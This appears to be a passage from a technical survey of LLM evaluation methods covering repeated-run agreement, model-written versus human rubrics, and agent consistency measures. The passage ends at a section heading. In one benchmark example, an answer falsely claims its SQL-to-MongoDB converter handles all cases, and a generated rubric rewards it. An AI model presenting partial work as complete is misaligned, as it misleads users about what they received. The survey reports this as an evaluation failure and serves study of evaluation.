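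On easy questions, the best models' errors seem to mostly vary between attempts, so asking again in other words should expose many of them. This works only if the user changes nothing but the wording. If the objects in the picture change too, the correct answer may also change, and different answers no longer indicate a mistake.

### Where agreement is informative

The table below compares the experiments on hard questions by what a filter for high agreement would achieve. High agreement means at least 0.75 for Llama and Qwen and at least 0.8 for the others. The finance figures measure consistency across different versions of a question.

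| Model | Questions | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, high agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | GPQA | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance | 8.7% | 5.8% |

Question difficulty mainly affects how likely a high-agreement answer is to be correct. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the filter cut the error rate by a third, about the same proportion as on the finance questions, but 28% of the answers it kept were wrong, compared with 5.8% there. Agreement is good evidence of correctness mainly on questions the model usually gets right. When a model is close to guessing, agreement doesn't help identify correct answers.

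Agreement is not necessarily more informative in a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached agreement of 0.8 on 88% of its questions, so filtering at that threshold can't remove many errors. Sonnet was slightly more accurate in this test, and its agreement had a rank correlation of 0.74 with correctness, against 0.44 for Opus. The exact gap is uncertain because the test had only 48 questions with ten runs each, but GPT-4.1 and its mini version differed in the same direction.

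The answer format is a weaker guide to whether agreement tracks correctness. Whole-number answers made agreement more informative on AIME, but most errors on FinQA's calculations were consistent across runs. The usefulness of agreement depends on whether the model's wrong answers differ between runs. None of these experiments measured that on hard questions with a model as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't provide an agreement threshold for it.

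## Do self-generated criteria ask for the right things?

A rubric can catch an error that a model makes in every run only if one of its criteria covers that error. *RubricArmor* (2026) identifies two faults in generated rubrics that can let bad answers through: omitting an essential criterion, and wording one so loosely that a wrong answer meets it. Good answers can also lose points when a rubric requires things the user doesn't need. Researchers have compared model-written and human-written rubrics for the same requests to find out how often such faults change a verdict.

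### Three ways to judge the same pair

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests that involve everyday matters, programming, science and math, following exact instructions, and safety. Earlier datasets had recorded which answer in each pair people preferred. A judge is correct when it picks the same one, so guessing would be right half the time.

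Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. For each request, two of them worked independently without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only what they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Seven models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
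|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Every judge did 22 to 28 percentage points better with the human rubric than with its own. DeepSeek gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but it had started well below chance, so more than half of that gain only brought it up to chance. The other six judges gained 2 to 7 points.

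A judge can score below 50% because Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs to be hard. They kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request had several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long or had neater formatting.
- Judge models made at least two reasoning errors when they assessed the pair.

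A judge that favors long, polished answers will therefore do worse than chance. The accuracies in the table are weak evidence of how well judges do on ordinary requests, where the better answer is often obvious.

People also set the standard twice, since they chose the preferred answers and wrote the rubrics that predicted those choices best. Some of the advantage may come from shared taste. But a smaller test suggests that the quality of the rubric matters more than who applies it. On 100 of the pairs, two people and Gemini each judged with both kinds of rubric:

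| Who judged | With human rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People who had to follow Gemini's rubrics were much worse at judging than Gemini was with human-written rubrics. Nobody tested how well these people would have judged without a rubric.

### What the generated rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics criterion by criterion. Recall is the share of human criteria that have a match in the generated rubric. The unmatched share is the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the human rubric. Suppose the annotators wrote four criteria and a model wrote ten. If two of the four have a match, recall is 50%, and if three of the ten match something, the unmatched share is 70%. These are the results for five methods of generating rubrics, including TICK:

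| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26% | 74% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35% | 54% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40% | 76% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 48% | 73% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 54% | 69% |

Even the longest rubrics missed about half of what the annotators considered essential. CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

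The paper calls the share of unmatched criteria a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh. A sensible criterion counts as unmatched if the annotators left it out as inessential or included only a slightly narrower version of it. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary individual criteria were to the request. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. Omissions are therefore probably a bigger problem than irrelevant criteria.

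Generating more rubrics did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the model revise its rubric over several rounds did not help either. But adding more human criteria did help. Gemini's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request to 85.3% with up to eight.

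The flat result resembles the limit on voting, because more rubrics mostly repeat the criteria the model tends to write. If the first 31 rubrics don't include a criterion for whether the request is possible, the 32nd probably won't either.

### A rubric that rewards the misleading answer

In one of the benchmark's requests, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". SQL is a standard language for querying databases. MongoDB is a database whose query language differs so much from SQL that no short program could convert every query. Answer A gives a partial converter but describes it as handling everything. Answer B explains that full conversion isn't feasible and gives code for a limited set of queries.

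| | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "All the cases" | The answer must admit that this is unrealistic | The answer must handle them all |
| Scope | The answer must define which queries it supports | No criterion |
| Code | The code must work for the supported queries | The code must use a particular library and design pattern, which the user never requested |
| Answer A | Rejected | Accepted |
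| Answer B | Accepted | Rejected |

The judge followed the generated rubric correctly and so chose the misleading answer. Repeating the grading would not have helped, because the rubric penalized honesty about the limits of the code.

Another user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. If the 120,000 is a single deposit with yearly compounding, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%, so the answer depends on the rate. The human rubric required the model to ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

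Generated rubrics had the same problem with safety requests. When a user asked for sexualized content about a real celebrity, the generated rubric checked whether the answer supplied the details, so a refusal failed. Across the rubric methods Zhang and colleagues tested, accuracy on safety pairs was 25% to 39% with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% with human ones.

In all three cases, the model turned the request into a checklist without checking whether it could or should be carried out as written. Generated criteria are therefore least trustworthy for requests that are impossible, incomplete or improper.

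### Errors that remain with human rubrics

Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong on 15% to 27% of the pairs. Some of those errors came from how they applied the criteria. One request required a complete replacement for code that places planets. The judge noted that one answer didn't include the complete code, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another pair, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own.

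Better judging could remove some of these errors. Using the human rubrics, people made 8 errors on the 100 pairs they judged, and Gemini made 17 on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating essential criteria from optional ones and giving the criteria explicit weights. Software could then reject any answer that fails an essential criterion, however highly the judge rates its other qualities.

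### When a self-written rubric is worse than none

The gap between human and generated rubrics has held up in a second experiment, but the small benefit of a self-written rubric has not. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran RubricBench again with their own instructions and five judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% |
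| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| Average | 57.4% | 57.3% |

Three of the five judges did worse with their own rubric. GPT-4o-mini lost 4 points, though it had gained 6.5 in the original experiment. Its accuracy without a rubric differed by 16 points between the two experiments, so the wording of the instructions matters more here than the rubric.

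Self-written rubrics clearly lowered accuracy on easier pairs. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general collections of answer pairs, and its average accuracy fell from 87.0% without a rubric to 78.5% with its own. Its accuracy on precise instructions rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70.2%. The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues reports that simple generated rubrics also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

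These results conflict with those of Furuhashi and colleagues, who found that most of their judges were better at choosing between answers when given a checklist. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues told the judge to use only the rubric and add no other criteria. If a rubric omits the decisive fault, the judge must ignore it, even if it would otherwise have detected it. A rubric may do less harm when it supplements the judge's overall assessment, but neither experiment compared the two uses.

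### Breaking an answer and improving it

A rubric can also guide revisions or reveal that a system's answers have become worse. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested these uses separately in October 2026. They took 105 medical questions from HealthBench. GPT-5.6-Terra answered them, and three models wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answer or the physicians' rubric. The experiment then had three steps:

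1. Grade the answer with both the generated rubric and the expert one.
2. Have GPT-5.6-Terra edit the answer as little as possible so that it meets every generated criterion, or so that it meets none.
3. Grade the edited answer with the expert rubric.

For edits that improve the answer, the measure is

$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{expert criteria met after} - \text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria not met before}}$$

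Suppose an answer meets 8 of 14 expert criteria. After it is edited to satisfy the generated rubric, it meets two more but no longer meets one of the original eight. The net gain is one of the six unmet criteria, or 17%. For edits that make the answer worse, the measure is the net loss as a share of the criteria it previously met. The researchers also did the reverse, editing answers to fit the expert rubric and grading them with the generated one.

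| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Loses 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had met |
| Fail every expert criterion | Loses 40% to 65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| Meet every generated criterion | Gains 11% of the missing expert criteria with Claude Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant share with the other two models' |
| Meet every expert criterion | Gains a significant share of the missing generated criteria only with Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

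Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote rubrics. Even with Opus 5's rubrics, an answer that met every generated criterion still failed about nine in ten of the expert criteria it had failed before.

This is probably because both rubrics contain the obvious requirements, which a strong model already meets. The requirements it misses are more specialized, and the two rubrics overlap less on those. On a similarity scale from 0 to 9, generated criteria that the original answer met scored about 4.5 against their closest expert criterion, while those it failed scored about 3.5.

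The large losses should be discounted somewhat because the harmful edits were much bigger. Making an answer fail the whole generated rubric cut it to 42% of its original length on average, and such a short answer would lose points on almost any rubric. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time, and answers edited to fail a single criterion kept 92% of their length. In these edits, fixing a failed generated criterion improved no expert criterion in 82% to 87% of cases, whereas breaking one that the answer had met harmed no expert criterion in only 47% to 57%. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, although these harmful edits still changed about twice as many words as the helpful ones.

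The pattern also depends on which model wrote the answer. It appeared with most of the other models that Skalnes and colleagues tried, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

For medical questions like these, generated rubrics are better at detecting decline than at guiding improvement. If scores drop after a company changes its chatbot's instructions, the answers have probably become worse. But if the company revises the answers until they meet every generated criterion, the perfect score is only weak evidence that a physician would find them better. Training might work better than editing, since it can change more than the few phrases a criterion requires. Skalnes and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on generated rubrics raised scores on expert rubrics.

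The same study gives two reasons to treat comparisons with human rubrics cautiously. Overlap between generated and expert rubrics ranged from 0.1 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how the researchers defined a match. RubricBench's recall figures would presumably also change with a different definition. When the researchers repeated Dhole's test of whether a rubric scores a physician's answer higher than a deliberately poor one, even the expert rubrics did so only about 60% of the time.

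### One model's criteria in another model's hands

A rubric is more useful if different judges apply it in the same way. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, February 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote criteria for four tasks: chatting, following instructions, summarizing news and summarizing biomedical papers. The models wrote one rubric per task, so the criteria were broad qualities such as coherence and accuracy.

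Each model scored outputs with its own criteria, once with sample scores in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores agreed at least 70% of the time in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o was among the more stable models. Its scores agreed at least 85% of the time on three tasks, but only 59% of the time on news summaries.

The models then applied criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance), depended heavily on the task:

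| Who wrote the criteria | Chat | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

The ranges cover the individual criteria. For biomedical summaries, the models barely agreed on any of them, including accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody should generate a rubric once and use it with every model. That is good advice for specialized subjects, but Llama's criteria for chat worked well across models.

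Using human criteria didn't make models' scores for biomedical summaries match people's. When the models used criteria from the original dataset, their scores correlated with people's at between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for chat. A judge that doesn't know the subject can't reliably grade accuracy, whoever chose the criterion. Human rubrics may have helped so much in RubricBench because the criteria there were much more specific. A criterion that states what a correct answer contains gives the judge knowledge that a word like "accuracy" doesn't.

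### Better rubrics without human labels

Several newer methods try to close the gap with human rubrics. The simplest use more computation on each rubric without changing the models. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), Shen and colleagues split broad criteria into narrower ones until these distinguish between sample answers. They remove misleading or redundant criteria and give less weight to those that tend to pass and fail together. Otherwise, two criteria that both reward thoroughness would count it twice.

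The judge needs no training, and Shen and colleagues report significantly better accuracy. The gain did not appear when Sun and colleagues reproduced the method on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B. The method was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% when the judge wrote its own rubric.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a method that needs only the request, without human labels or a specially trained model. Models propose changes to a rubric and compare the versions on pairs of artificial answers. Its weakness is that models must also supply these test cases. For the SQL request, the comparison would expose the missing criterion only if one of the artificial answers included the fact that full conversion was impossible and the model recognized that answer as the better one.

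Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, train a model to write better rubrics by using agreement among its own rubrics. The model writes eight rubrics for the same request. For each one, a second model writes an answer designed to satisfy it, and then grades every answer with every rubric. The main reward for a rubric is the average score of its answer:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

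Here $s_{ij}$ is the score that rubric $j$ gives to the answer written for rubric $i$, $P_j$ is the highest score possible on rubric $j$, and $m$ is the number of valid rubrics. Suppose there are three rubrics, and the answer written for the first scores 100%, 80% and 60% on them. The first rubric's reward is then 0.80. If the answer written for a narrow third rubric scores 40%, 50% and 100%, that rubric's reward is 0.63. Other, smaller rewards favor criteria that separate good answers from bad ones and don't repeat each other.

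This stage uses no human labels. Before it, the researchers trained the model on about 207,000 existing or synthetic examples of rubrics. They tested the result on 700 medical, financial, legal and research questions with expert rubrics, by ranking answers from eight models with both rubrics and measuring the rank correlation:

| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before any training | 0.17 |
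| The same model after learning from examples | 0.32 |
| The same model after training on agreement | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 |

With this training, a small model wrote rubrics about as good as those of much larger ones. Training on agreement helped even though sampling more rubrics had not helped in RubricBench. The two results are compatible if a model can produce many relevant criteria but includes only some of them in any one rubric, because the training rewards it for including more of them at once. The training can't reward a criterion that appears in none of the eight rubrics.

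A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, and it was only 0.32 on the medical questions. The correlation fell to 0.21 when the researchers compared only the three best answers to each question. As in the experiment by Skalnes and colleagues, generated rubrics are least informative when the answers are already good.

### Learning from human choices

Sun and colleagues came closest to matching human rubrics. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, starts from about 36,600 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that the better answer meets and the worse one doesn't. Training then weights the criteria, concentrates on pairs that the rubrics still get wrong, and adds new criteria for them. This produces a bank of 1,024 criteria, from which a small program picks six for each new request without seeing the answers.

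With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this raised accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% to 82.8%, compared with 83.1% using human rubrics. The bank also worked with four other judges without retraining. The method needs no human-written rubrics, but it depends on tens of thousands of human verdicts, which are outside evidence.

Most of the gain came from the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Models can evidently generate useful criteria, but weighting them well requires human choices.

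The bank and the human rubrics nearly tied but led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, so the near-tie doesn't show that the bank finds the same requirements. Nearly half of the benchmark concerns programming or science, yet the bank's programming and science criteria made up only 34 of about 45,700 selections. Safety criteria made up almost a third of selections, although only 7% of the pairs are about safety. Most programming answers therefore passed or failed on general qualities. Sun and colleagues give examples of the resulting mistakes, such as broken but well-formatted code scoring above plainer code that works.

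The bank may have learned people's general preferences among answers more than the needs of each request. Its training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the remaining ones could still reflect the same annotators' preferences. On the three easier collections, the bank averaged 87.2%, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 87.0% without any rubric.

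Safety is still its clearest weakness on RubricBench, where its accuracy is 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics. HelpSteer3 contains few examples of good refusals to learn from, and only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety.

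## What repeated runs reveal about agents

Repeated runs of a single question give only answers to compare, but an agent also leaves a record of what it did. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund, and the airline runs the request five times on copies of its database. The runs can differ in several ways:

| What to compare | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Final result | Three runs approve the refund and two refuse it |
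| Tools chosen | One run never looks up the refund policy |
| Order of actions | One run pays the refund before it checks the booking |
| Arguments (the details an agent passes to a tool) | One run refunds $240 and another refunds $204 |
| Resources | One run makes 4 tool calls and another makes 40 |

The airline uses copies because five live runs could pay five refunds. Each run needs a fresh copy because otherwise the refund would already be paid when the second run started, and the runs would no longer be independent attempts at the same task.

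### Agreement and pass^k

These comparisons work without an answer key, so they don't measure whether the agent succeeded, and all five runs could wrongly refuse the refund.

Researchers who do have an answer key often use a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for agents that serve simulated customers under a company's rules. A run succeeds if the database ends in the state that annotators specified in advance. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

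$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^3. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 50%, while one that succeeds in half of its runs on every task has a pass^3 of only 12.5%.

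Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 60% of τ-bench tasks in single runs, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was 25%. If it had had the same 60% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been under 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train tool-using agents, also reports this measure. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate. A ratio of 1 means the agent always succeeds on the tasks it can do.

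### Voting on the answer or withholding it

Without an answer key, there are two simple ways to use several runs of an agent. One is to return the majority answer, and the other is to answer only when the runs agree. Mehta compared them on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from two passages. The agent had three tools, for searching titles, opening a text and submitting an answer. Four models each answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta then repeatedly drew three of the ten runs:

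| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most 2 percentage points. Mehta contrasts this with the gains of 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 for voting on single questions. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Wang and colleagues used 40 runs and much weaker models. With ten runs, voting added 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, but lowered Gemini's result by 0.4.

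Answering only when all three runs agreed helped much more, except with Gemini. But the rule also withholds many correct answers. The figures imply that when the three runs did not all agree, their vote was still right about 73% of the time for Claude, 70% for GPT-5 and 62% for Llama. The rule therefore makes sense where a wrong answer does much more harm than a referral to a person. Stricter rules added little. When GPT-5 answered only if all five runs agreed, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, but coverage fell to 48.1%.

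Comparing runs also detected errors better than asking an agent how confident it was. On 100 of the questions, with three of the models, consistency across five runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the agent's own confidence rating.

### Wrong turns that runs share

Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to agents committing early to a wrong path. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born, and two films have the same title. An agent that opens the text about the wrong film will correctly find that film's director and the director's birthplace, but its answer will be wrong because of the mistake in the first step.

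Early commitment explains why a single run doesn't recover from a mistake, but a vote goes wrong only if many runs make the same mistake. For that to happen, something all the runs share, such as a search tool that lists the wrong film first, has to lead them to the same wrong text.

The evidence for early commitment is mixed. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% of those where they diverged later. But across the four models, agreement at the second step predicted a correct final answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, close to chance. Mehta did not change any agent's early steps, so the study cannot show that early mistakes caused the errors.

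Mehta counted an error as consistent if the majority answer was wrong and the ten runs followed no more than two different sequences of actions. Llama made such errors on 5.5% of questions, and the other models on 9% to 10%. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, which may be why Llama gained the most from voting. In the experiments on single questions, repeated runs could also catch fewer errors when a model's answers were more consistent.

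Mehta says withholding answers barely helped Gemini because of consistent errors, but GPT-5 had the same share of them (9%). A more likely reason is that Gemini's runs often took different paths to the same wrong answer. The table implies that three Gemini runs agreed on a wrong answer on about 17% of questions, compared with about 7% for GPT-5. Comparing Gemini's paths was far more informative than comparing its answers. Its runs were right 86.5% of the time when the ten runs on a question followed one or two sequences of actions, and 41.2% when they followed four or more.

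Gemini also shows how a technical fault can be mistaken for agreement among ten separate runs. At first, more than 99% of its runs followed identical sequences because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting. Mehta had to change a second sampling setting before the runs varied.

### Hard questions and disagreement

Disagreement between runs might only be a sign that a question is hard. To check this, Mehta grouped the questions by the average success rate of all four models. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model was right when its runs followed at most two sequences of actions than when they followed four or more:

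| Questions | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 17.6 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 45.3 |
| 132 easy | 11.2 | 6.8 | −0.5 | 16.5 |
| 32 medium | 6.7 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 34.3 |
| 36 hard | −5.6 | 8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |

The gaps are much smaller within each group than overall, so difficulty explains much of the relationship. After adjustment for difficulty, the relationship remained fairly strong for Gemini and weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

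The negative figures for hard questions come mostly from the grading. An automatic check rejected "Kelly Osbourne", for example, because the reference answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". About 30% of the consistent "errors" on hard questions were correct answers of this kind. With a more lenient measure, word overlap, all four models scored 9 to 16 points higher on the hard questions where their runs were consistent.

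Disagreement between runs would be useful even if it only showed which questions are hard, because someone without an answer key doesn't know that. Adjusting for difficulty matters more to someone who already knows that a set of questions is easy. On the easy questions, Claude's consistency did not predict whether it was right.

### Which tools, in what order, with what details

Many agent tasks have no short answer to vote on. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting and emails the guests will word the invitation differently on every run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) therefore compared actions. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each performed 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so any differences came from the models.

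The similarity between two sequences of tools is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one sequence into the other}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

In one task, the agent had to find an email, look up a contact and create a calendar event. If one run did all three and another skipped the contact, their sequences differ by one edit and the longer has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of details two runs shared by the number of distinct details across both. If both runs emailed Alice but worded the message differently, they share one of three distinct details (Alice and the two messages), for a score of 0.33.

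Averaged over all pairs of runs, the agreement score was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. Agreement on tools predicted success. When the tool score was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Agreement on arguments had no statistically significant correlation with success (0.12).

Part of the first result follows from how Yagubyan defined success. A run could succeed only if it called every required tool. Skipping one therefore made the run fail and, if other runs had called that tool, also lowered the agreement on tools. Judging success by something other than which tools a run called, such as the final state of the calendar, would have been a fairer test.

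The result for arguments also needs caution, because the grader checked a few important details, such as the recipient's address or the date of a meeting, and ignored the wording of messages. Different wording lowered the agreement score without affecting success, which could hide the effect of details that matter. Comparing only the amounts, dates and names might predict success better, but Yagubyan did not test this.

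The study compared groups of ten runs, so it shows which combinations of model and task are unreliable, but not whether a run that differs from the other nine is the one that failed. Yagubyan recommends watching an agent's first two tool calls, because 60% of the first differences between runs arose there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so runs had few later calls in which to diverge. Longer tasks might not show this pattern.

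Vague requests lowered agreement more than the choice of model did. Agreement was 0.79 for tools and 0.52 for arguments on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on clear ones. There are several good ways to prepare for a meeting, so disagreement on such a request may mean only that the user should have been more specific.

The number of steps can vary a great deal on longer tasks. Mehta ran the same four models five times each on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The average run took 10.5 steps with GPT-5 and 81.8 with Gemini. Ranking the models by how much their step counts varied gave the same order as on HotpotQA, which suggests that steadiness depends partly on the model. Mehta recorded success on only 10 of these tasks, so the experiment does not show whether steadier runs produce better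 code.

### Repairing errors and spoiling correct answers

A system that detects disagreement can also replace the answer instead of withholding it. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, from October 2026, Sethi (2026) gives an identity for the effect on accuracy:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share of tasks repaired} - \text{share of tasks spoiled}$$

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong. A consistency check flags 15 results, of which 10 are wrong and 5 are right. The agent retries those 15 tasks, correcting 3 of the wrong results and replacing 1 of the right ones with a wrong one. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%, even though the check flagged half of the errors. Even a perfect signal, with an AUROC of 1, would not improve accuracy if every replacement were also wrong.

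One experiment tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in a text game about finding and moving objects in a house. Before each action, the software asked the model for the action again with three reworded prompts. If fewer than half of the replies matched the original action, the software replaced it with a newly sampled one. The average share of matching replies in a game separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. There were 11 successes and 19 failures, which make 209 pairs of one success and one failure, and the success had the higher average in about 207 of them. But the agent succeeded at the same 11 games without the check.

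Sethi then played each game three times with the check and three times without it. Again no outcome changed, with 33 successes in 90 games either way. The check raised model calls per game from 5.87 to 25.34, a factor of 4.32. Sethi did not record how often it replaced an action in these games. It may have done so rarely, or its replacements may have been no better than the originals. The games also included only 26 different tasks, too few to rule out an average effect of up to about 11 points in either direction.

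The signal could still have been useful for choosing which games a person should take over, because the games with the lowest scores would have been ones the agent was about to lose. Someone would first have to check that the signal is as good partway through a game as at the end.

### Too few errors to show a benefit

A second set of experiments used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much stronger model, on 60 grade-school math problems and 60 house games. Only four of its initial answers to the math problems were wrong, so a check that replaces wrong answers could have repaired at most four, too few for a statistically significant result.

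The reason is that a significance test looks only at the tasks whose outcome changed. If a method makes no real difference, each change is equally likely to be a repair or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance that $m$ changes all go the same way is

$$2 \times 0.5^m$$

This is 12.5% for four changes, 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six. The usual threshold is 5%, so a check must make at least six repairs to pass the test, and even a perfect check could not have done so here. Sethi recommends counting the initial errors before running such a comparison. It is also important to report how often the check acted. In the main comparison, the three checks replaced none of the answers to the 60 math problems, so the result does not show whether replacing answers would have helped.

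This problem will become more common as agents improve, because a better agent leaves fewer errors to repair. Sethi calculates that reliably detecting a true improvement of 5 points would take 157 tasks, and that a test with 60 tasks would detect it only 7.9% of the time.

The house games left more room for improvement. One policy, which Sethi had proposed earlier in 2026, uses agreement to decide when to stop sampling. The agent samples two possible actions at each step, adds up to two more if fewer than 75% agree, and then takes the most common one. It gained more than any other method:

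| Method | Games won | Gained / lost compared with one proposal | Calls per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 86.7% | | 6.25 |
| Stop when samples agree | 93.3% | 4 / 0 | 13.93 |
| Always vote among four | 91.7% | 3 / 0 | 25.33 |
| Always vote among five | 88.3% | 1 / 0 | 32.58 |
| Mildly reworded prompts | 90.0% | 2 / 0 | 25.48 |

The gain of 6.7 points has a 95% interval from 1.7 to 13.3, and it was the only one of 12 comparisons whose interval excluded zero. But four gains without a loss have a 12.5% probability under the coin-toss test, so this result does not meet the standard Sethi applies to the math problems. Voting among five actions also did worse than voting among four, which suggests that chance played a large part in these differences.

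The policy of voting on each action is still promising because it can prevent a wrong turn if most of the samples avoid it. Mehta's vote took place after every run had finished, which was too late to undo a wrong turn.

### Consistency in fifteen models

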